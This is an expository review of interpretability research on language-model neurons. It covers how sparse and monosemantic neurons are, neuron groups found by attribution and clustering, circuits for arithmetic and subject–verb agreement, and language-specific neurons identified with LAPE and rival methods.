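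Removing weak activations is one way to test how much they matter. Tigges and colleagues did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among these neurons on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised loss by 2.9%.

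If the original loss is 2.00, such a rise brings it to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small average drop given how much was removed, but some abilities may decline more than the average suggests. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which occur when a neuron's gate value and linear value are both negative. These activations are usually weak, so at least some weak activations seem to matter.

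The test also can't show that a neuron carries only one concept. A neuron could fire strongly on 5% of tokens, and those tokens could be spread across ten unrelated topics. Superposition depends on concepts being rare, so sparse activity is compatible with it.

Tigges and colleagues therefore also traced which earlier neurons caused each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons each activation affected. They grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

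This approach has an advantage over reading passages, because two passages that look different to a person can involve the same computation. It also makes it easier to see how a model handles a neuron with two uses, since other active neurons can indicate which use applies. But the number of modes still depends on how different two circuits must be to count as separate.

### Testing the descriptions

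If a neuron has only a few uses, a short description should be enough to predict its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write such descriptions, then gave the descriptions to another model. They report three results:

- Given a passage that activates the neuron and a random one, the model could tell which was which with 95% accuracy.
- The model predicted the neuron's activations token by token where it fires strongly. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron causes, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
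- From the description alone, it was possible to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is easier to reach than it may seem, because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. A vague description such as "places in the western United States" could also score well. A harder test would use passages about Utah. The 73% is more informative because it requires getting the activation strength right on each token, though only in the range where the neuron is easiest to describe. Text that produces a record activation shows that the description captures something the neuron responds to, but not that it captures everything.

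Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions and that a short description can cover them.

These results also depend on the text that the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions should also be tested on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron might have one clear use in ordinary text and a different one on these inputs. The post reports no experiments, but it sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

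### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap count the concepts that a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than the kinds of text that activate it. The "John" neuron, for example, is polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, but it adds only one concept. They used the J-lens to read output vectors and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

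This is evidence against one version of superposition. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that helped to represent many unrelated concepts would have to use the same vector for all of them. We would expect that vector to be a compromise and its readout to show a mixture, but in nearly all the sampled cases the readout showed no mixture.

The evidence is weaker for early layers. The J-lens works poorly on them, and Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond to hundreds of unrelated phrases. A neuron can also have a clean readout and still be unhelpful. If a neuron promotes "John" in twenty contexts and the name is wrong in half of them, it still writes one concept, but other neurons have to correct it. To explain a particular prediction, a researcher would still need to know about those errors.

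A label for what a neuron writes would also be less useful if the same vector meant different things in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

They also looked at facts, the usual example of a distributed code. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with earlier work. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, might involve neurons for France, for capitals and for Paris. A fact distributed across many neurons can therefore be made up of interpretable parts, and a model could store more facts than it has neurons by combining the same parts in different ways.

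### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, instead of fixing the number of neurons.

In all four families of dense models (models without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold:

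| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures are consistent with most neurons having one main function, since a larger model may detect more properties of each token and use a separate neuron for each property. They still weaken the hope that clean neurons would make a model easy to understand, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token. Explaining a particular prediction takes far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, but those neurons explain only that prediction.

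The figure of 92.2% also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. The model needs only 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

Mixture-of-experts routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will appear to respond only to numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, which clusters similar vectors, instead of by the router's choices. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends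 much less on what the token is. The problem doesn't affect Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router.

### What counts as one concept?

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) studied how Qwen3.8-27B handles patterns that recur in many subjects, such as a tipping point, and found that very few neurons serve only one pattern or one topic. This sounds like the opposite of Cammarata's conclusion.

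In the main experiment, the model was given a text and asked to name its pattern and its subject. Nordfors then zeroed a set of neurons associated with the pattern or the subject, at every token and in every layer. Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. With the tipping-point set zeroed, the model still identified the subject of a text about legislative gridlock as political science, but it no longer identified the tipping point. With the politics set zeroed, it named the pattern as a glass transition, which Nordfors counts as the same pattern, but gave the subject as the physics of glass-like solids. Zeroing at least as many random neurons did not change the answers.

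So the sets do different things even though they overlap, but the separation isn't always clean. When Nordfors zeroed the tipping-point neurons for a text about collapsing ecosystems, the model called the text nonsense and gave its subject as "Ecological Nonsense". The scoring still counted the subject as correct, but the model seems to have lost more than the tipping-point pattern. Nordfors also doesn't describe how neurons were assigned to patterns and topics, so it's hard to judge what it means for a neuron to be assigned to several.

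Nordfors regards the overlap as superposition, but ordinary composition could also produce it. A neuron for extinction would contribute to both the topic of ecology and the concept of a tipping point, because ecologists often describe extinctions in terms of tipping points. Cammarata would count this neuron as having one function, whereas Nordfors would count it as shared. Nordfors's most specialised example similarly responds mainly to the tipping point, and a little to ecology and thermodynamics, where tipping points are common.

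The answer can also depend on whether a rater looks at what comes before a token or after it. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat". The tool that flagged them had considered only the preceding text. Cammarata says that a neuron's apparently unrelated functions almost always turn out to be related in similar ways.

That may be right, but a rater who can choose between past context, future context, training history and loose association can probably connect almost any two things. Researchers could check this by mixing real neurons with artificial ones, each made by combining the activating passages of two randomly chosen neurons. If raters who didn't know which were which also gave most of the artificial neurons one main job, the 90% would reflect the raters' ability to find connections more than how the model works. inneratom-ai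 plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim but has not yet published it.

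## Groups of neurons that work together

Even a neuron with one clear function may matter little by itself. The largest Pythia model, for example, barely relies on its French neuron, perhaps because other neurons have similar functions.

Researchers also label groups of neurons, for example as the neurons that make a vowel follow "an" or that add two numbers. To support such a label, they need to show that the neurons belong together and that the model's output depends on the group.

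### Neurons that fire together

Neurons can be grouped by comparing their activations. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treated neurons' outputs like signals from a brain scan and separated them into networks with independent component analysis, a statistical method for unmixing signals. Masking certain networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the model. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) divided neurons into blocks and found that neurons specialised in the same function were concentrated in some of them. This grouping stabilised early in training, before the functions of individual neurons did.

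Neurons that fire together can have little effect on the model's predictions. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, sorted 20 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small into three tiers by how often each fires when neuron 11.2123 is strongly active. The five neurons in the top tier fire on nearly the same tokens and account for 54% of the size of the layer's output on those tokens. Zeroing all five raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by only 0.2%. Zeroing the ten neurons in the middle tier, which contribute less to the output, raised it by 1.3%. Balogh describes the scheme as diagnostic rather than causal.

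### Finding groups from shared influence

Shilov and colleagues instead grouped neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, without choosing any tasks in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about 500,000 prompts for behaviours that seemed likely to depend on few neurons. On each prompt, they looked only at the last token, where the model predicts what comes next.

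They first gave each neuron an attribution score:

score = | activation × ∂ log p(top token) / ∂ activation |

The derivative measures how quickly the log probability of the model's top prediction changes with the neuron's activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives a score that estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron. If the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, so zeroing the neuron should cut the predicted token's probability by nearly half. The score is only an estimate because the derivative may change as the activation falls to zero.

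For each prompt, the researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons.

They then built a graph that connects neurons selected on the same prompts. Neurons that are selected often will share some prompts by chance, so the researchers converted the number of prompts each pair shares into a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations that number is above the number expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. For example, two neurons selected on 10,000 and 20,000 of 10 million prompts should share about 20 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If they share 1,000, the z-score is about 220. The graph includes only pairs that share at least five prompts and have a z-score of at least 8.

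Next, the Leiden algorithm divided the graph into communities, which are groups with strong connections inside them. The version used here looks for the division with the highest value of

Σ over groups [ total connection strength inside − γ × number of pairs inside ]

A group adds to this total only if the average connection strength across its pairs of neurons is greater than γ, the resolution. A high γ therefore produces small, tightly connected groups. No single value suits every mechanism, so the researchers pooled the groups from six values between 32 and 1,024. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 always-on neurons.

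Up to this point, a group is only a candidate. The researchers tested each one on new prompts by zeroing neurons at the last token, in some or all of the layers that the group spans:

| Test | Neurons zeroed in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence from the normal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
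| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model was initially certain of one token, reaching the KL divergence threshold of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and reaching the threshold of 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended with "an". This shows that the group is specific to "an", but it doesn't show how often the model relies on the group when "an" occurs. To measure that, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them, and tested the six members found in layers 2 to 14.

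On these prompts, removing the six neurons gives a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gives a median of 0.053. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, removing the six changes the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Removing them has little effect on a few prompts, such as those ending in "to give you an", where the familiar phrase is enough to predict "example".

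Zeroing nearly all the neurons in those layers did less damage (a median of 3.15) than zeroing the six alone. This may be because some of the other neurons push towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the group passes its tests. They kept the always-on neurons active and zeroed the rest of the MLP neurons in the six layers.

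| Members of the group kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.07 |
| 5.3846 and 12.14182 | About 0.2 |
| All except 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.65 |
| 14.11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except 14.11888, 5.3846 and 12.14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14.11888 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are ablated, but ablating it alone makes almost no difference. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. This is the clearest advantage of labeling the neurons as a group rather than separately.

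In some groups, the other neurons can't compensate when one is removed. For example, in a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing neuron 23.6134 alone raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6-terra to classify the 5,281 groups found at γ = 256 that explained at least ten prompts. For each group, they gave it up to 100 prompts on which the group had passed, with the studied model's predictions before and after ablation.

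| Class | Example | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Promotes "each" where "each other" fits | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Lowers the probability of "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closes a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | Promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Completes "arch" as "archives" or "archaic" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
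| Topic | Promotes football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adds two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | No consistent effect | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Grammar groups are rare, but each covers about five times as many prompts as the average group. Topic groups each cover about a third as many as the average. Suppression neurons are concentrated in the last layers, while neurons for retrieval and computation are most common in layers 17 to 22.

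The researchers warn that this classification only illustrates what the groups might do, and that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. They also told the classifier which label to prefer when several fit, with suppression first, and how often to expect two of the rarer labels, so the percentages depend partly on these instructions. The classifier saw only prompts on which a group had passed, so it couldn't check whether the group does something else on other prompts.

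### How much the groups explain

For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if the same group must account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups limited to 16 neurons can still explain one layer's contribution on about 6.7% of prompts.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the size of each group and the layers it spans. In a smaller run used for this comparison, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, while the real groups covered 9.9%. Random groups sometimes pass because they still consist of influential neurons, and each gets several chances with different sets of layers.

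In the smaller run, the researchers also ranked neurons by the size of their activation, ignoring the derivative. The resulting groups covered only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. So how strongly neurons fire on a prompt is a poor guide to which ones work together on it.

The rest of the model runs normally during the tests, so the 10.3% figure doesn't mean that the groups fully explain one prediction in ten. It isn't an upper limit either. A prompt counts only if removing nearly all the neurons in the tested layers changes the prediction substantially, and the model may not need those layers for some of the other 90%. The method can also miss groups if the 10 million prompts contain too few examples of a behaviour.

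### Circuits for a chosen task

Arora and colleagues instead started with a task and looked for the neurons that perform it. Such a set of neurons, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit. For subject–verb agreement, they used pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B favours the correct verb form over the incorrect one. For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

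To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, and 0 for the model with every neuron averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The same formula applied to everything outside the circuit should give a value near 0. If it doesn't, the circuit is missing neurons that matter.

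About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries were no smaller for the same accuracy. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier work, partly because it compared autoencoder entries with the coordinates of the MLP output rather than with neuron activations. The rest of the gap came from the attribution method, integrated gradients, which averages derivatives at several points between two inputs. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which simplifies the model's nonlinear steps in much the same way as the R-lens.

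A transcoder is a model trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active entries from a large dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that entries closely matching a single neuron accounted for about half of all entry activations in late layers, which helps explain why neurons do so well. Such matches were much less common in early layers.

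Learned dictionary entries also did better than neurons on specific two-word phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best entry for each of 1,500 phrases, its strongest activation was on the phrase 75.6% of the time. This almost never happened for neurons, so we shouldn't expect them to match learned dictionaries on every task.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and chose 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

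This is good evidence that the model works out the state before the capital. But the groups came from a hand-picked tenth of the circuit, so they don't show that the rest is equally easy to interpret.

### The 28 addition neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a group of neurons that do different parts of one calculation. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to add numbers and to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. For the month question, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

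To find the neurons responsible, they first trained a method called distributed alignment search to identify the few directions in the stream that carry the sum. They then measured what fraction of each output vector's length lies in those directions:

ω = |R w_out| / |w_out|

Here R projects a vector onto the chosen directions. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so with 16 directions, a random vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. In layer 18, 28 neurons scored above 0.4 for addition. The neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one that the researchers ignored.

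Zeroing the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer reduced accuracy only to 86%. The remaining errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons that help with such sums.

The neurons form clusters that each track the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A cluster with period 10 gives the same result for 2, 12 and 22, so it effectively tracks the last digit. We can picture each sum as an angle on a circle:

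angle = 360° × sum / period

For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle is 72° on the period-10 circle (22 is two full turns and a fifth) and 144° on the period-5 circle. Each neuron's output vector is an arrow on its cluster's circle, and the neuron's activation sets the arrow's length and can reverse its direction. The arrows add up to one that points to the correct angle, so no single neuron has to represent the answer.

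The cluster with period 2 has only two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When the researchers zeroed both, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, such as the month before or after. So these neurons help distinguish the correct answer from its neighbours after other clusters have narrowed down the options.

For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons combine the inputs using their two halves, a gate value and a linear value. In neuron 18.8887, the gate value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the linear value responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product therefore depends on both numbers.

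Knowing what the group computes also helps locate the model's mistakes. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying its internal state into an addition prompt produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made an error when converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how that conversion works, or whether other models use the same mechanism.

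In an earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) labelled arithmetic neurons one at a time in the closely related model Llama3-8B. They found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to do arithmetic, and they could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern, such as firing when the result is between 150 and 180. They concluded that the model combines many independent rules of thumb rather than following one algorithm.

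The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires on even sums implements a rule of thumb, but it can also be part of a coordinated calculation. The group account also describes how such neurons combine. But Nikankin and colleagues covered more layers and all four basic operations, so the findings about the 28 neurons can't replace their whole account.

Shilov and colleagues partly checked this with their search. They ranked the neurons in layer 18 by attribution score. The top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28, and the top 40 for weekdays included 14 of the 15 neurons selected for that task. But the addition group in their table has only eight neurons, spread over layers 18 and 19. A group can pass the tests on some prompts without being the whole mechanism.

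### Neurons in several groups and at earlier tokens

At each resolution, the Leiden algorithm assigns a neuron to exactly one group. If a neuron helps with both addition and dates, one of those groups will be incomplete, or the algorithm may merge two mechanisms that should be separate. Pooling the groups from six resolutions allows some overlap, but each division still has this problem.

Looking only at the last token is probably a more serious limitation. With "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, before others combine them at the equals sign. The search can find only the neurons that combine them.

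In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such distant effects occur. They traced what made a sample of Llama neurons fire and found that the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. They also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to predicting the next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time.

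ADAG groups neurons by which input tokens make them active and which output tokens they promote, at any position. It measures how similar two neurons are in each respect, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If either similarity is negative, the result is zero, which helps keep neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. Researchers have to choose the number of groups by hand, and the method covers only the prompts they give it.

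Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried the simpler approach of asking a language model to group components of Gemma-2-2B by their written descriptions. On questions about capitals, the language model placed 60.2% of transcoder entries in a group but only 21.6% of neurons. They suggest that many neurons have no clean concept. But they kept about 148 neurons per question and only about 45 entries, so the neurons probably included more with little influence. The language model grouped similar numbers of each, about 32 neurons and 27 entries per question.

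A group can also have an accurate label that explains little. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to transcoder entries on about 200 addition problems, the groups scored well on tests of whether their members belonged together. But only 12 of the 1,885 group labels described a step in the arithmetic. Most of the others referred to digits or symbols in the problem, such as "plus sign".

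## Neurons labelled by language, fact or task

Researchers found the addition neurons by choosing a task and then searching for the neurons responsible for it. They use a similar approach, contrastive selection, to label neurons by language, grammar or safety. They run the model on two or more kinds of input, measure a property of each neuron on each kind, and keep the neurons whose measurements differ most.

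This method can find a neuron even if its strongest activations have no obvious theme. But researchers choose the label before they search. A neuron that fires more on French text than on English text may respond to French grammar, to accented letters or to the names of French towns, and the comparison alone can't show which.

### An entropy score for language neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that many later studies adopted. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages and counted how often each neuron fired. In a gated model, they counted a neuron as firing whenever its gate value was positive, regardless of the linear value.

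If p_k is the share of tokens in language *k* on which a neuron fires, the score takes two steps:

q_k = p_k / (sum of p over all languages)

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

The first step turns the firing rates into shares that add up to 1. The second calculates the entropy of those shares, which is low if one language dominates. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of three other languages. The rates add up to 0.66, so French has a share of 0.60/0.66, or 0.909, and each of the others has 0.030. The score is

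−0.909 ln 0.909 − 3 × 0.030 ln 0.030 ≈ 0.09 + 0.32 ≈ 0.40

A neuron that fires equally often in all four languages has four shares of 0.25 and scores ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value. Here are these two invented neurons and three others:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires mainly on French | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Fires rarely, mainly on French | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.40 |
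| Fires on French and Spanish | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Falls silent on French | 2% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.15 |
| Fires equally on all | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |

Tang and colleagues needed another rule because the score doesn't measure how often a neuron fires overall, as the second neuron shows. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, but only if the neuron's firing rate in at least one language was above the 95th percentile of all the rates. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of tokens in that language.

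LAPE could also select the third neuron, because the method can label a neuron language-specific even if several languages share it (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025). The fourth neuron distinguishes French just as sharply as the first, but its score is much closer to that of a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on language.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results also depend heavily on the cutoffs.

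### What the model loses without them

In Llama 2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero at a time, had the model answer questions in six languages, and asked GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10. These are the grades for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
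|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language worsened most when that language's own neurons were removed, while removing random neurons made little difference. But related languages were poorly separated. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the model's score by 1.62 points in French and 1.50 in Spanish.

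Changing these neurons' activations can also change which language the model writes in. Llama 2 sometimes answers in English when the question is in another language. When the researchers raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the share of answers in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the grades for content barely changed. This control comes from many neurons together. In their study of Llama circuits, Arora and colleagues found numerous language neurons, but no single one that controlled the output language. They suggest each might have a narrower role, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

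Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can prefer a language without being needed for it. They gave Llama 2 7B a multiple-choice test in each of three languages and compared LAPE with their own method, zeroing the same number of neurons each time. Their method traces the model's output backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed, then looks for neurons whose contributions in one language are concentrated in a few extreme cases. This is the accuracy with different sets of neurons removed:

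| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the LAPE neurons did not reduce accuracy in Vietnamese. Removing the CRANE neurons reduced it to chance, but also lowered English accuracy by more than 10 points. So CRANE finds neurons that matter more, but it's less clear that they are specific to Vietnamese. Removing the Chinese set lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese.

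The accuracies above can't be compared directly with Tang and colleagues' grades. Le and Li also graded written answers, but these accuracies come only from multiple-choice tests, which mostly require understanding. To write an answer in Vietnamese, a model has to keep choosing Vietnamese words.

### Where the language neurons are

In Llama 2 70B, language neurons are concentrated at both ends of the network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text and found them most similar in the middle layers, where language neurons are rarest. They infer that early layers convert each language into a shared form and that late layers convert that form back into words.

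This U shape can be very lopsided. According to the counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the first quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B contains 5% of its LAPE neurons, and the last quarter contains 67%. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) likewise found language neurons mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned models, and suggests that instruction tuning moves the early conversion into shared parts of the network. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the imbalance, though, because the Llama-3.1-8B counts come from a model without it.

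### Two methods, two lists

The September 2026 study behind those counts proposes a rival to LAPE. Instead of asking how often a neuron fires in each language, it compares the full range of gate outputs, including negative ones. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the two distributions overlap:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min( f_k(v), f_k′(v) ) dv

Here f_k(v) is the density of the output value *v* on text in language *k*. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. In Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps the neuron only if no language in one group overlaps with a language in the other by more than about 0.40. The method would easily find the neuron in the earlier table that is inactive on French.

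In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE finds 43 neurons and the overlap method finds 22, with only one in common. Across the whole model, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the overlap method assigns 2,972 to a single language, with 989 in common.

To see which list is better, the researchers replaced each neuron's gate output with its average on the other languages and measured how much the loss rose:

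| Neurons | Number | Rise in loss on their own language | Rise on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Overlap method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

The neurons that only LAPE selects are the most numerous but have the weakest and least specific effect. As a control, shifting random neurons in the same layers by equally large amounts raised the loss by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the full set from the overlap method, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the result.

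LAPE and the overlap method disagree most about English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and speculated that a model trained mostly on English needs few. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 61 English neurons, and replacing their outputs raised the loss on English by 0.004. The overlap method selected 188, and replacing their outputs raised the loss by 1.47, which makes perplexity more than four times as high. About 70% of these 188 neurons have a negative average output on English text, and LAPE tends to miss such neurons because it counts only positive values. Tang and colleagues may therefore have found few English neurons partly because of how LAPE scores them.

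Setting the same English neurons to zero raises the loss by only 0.011, which makes them seem unimportant. But their usual output on English is already close to zero, so zeroing them changes little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LAPE, because the overlap method selects neurons whose averages differ between languages, and the test swaps those averages. However, the overlap method also did better in most languages when the researchers used zeroing instead.

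Chinese is an exception. The overlap method assigns only 27 neurons to Chinese alone, and replacing their outputs has almost no effect. It assigns another 232 to Chinese and Japanese together, and replacing their outputs raises the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many written characters, so these neurons may respond to the characters rather than to the languages.

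### Language or script?

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) by converting sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to the Latin alphabet, then running LAPE separately on the original and romanised text. If a neuron responds to Hindi as a language, LAPE should select it both times.

They measured agreement by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons with 46 in common would score 46/154, or 0.30. For most languages, the original and romanised versions scored below 0.3. The romanised lists shared almost no neurons with the English list, so the model doesn't simply treat romanised Hindi as a kind of English.

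Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. The lists for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts often scored above 0.7. These scores show that LAPE can give similar lists for two versions of a text, so its instability doesn't explain the low scores for romanised text.

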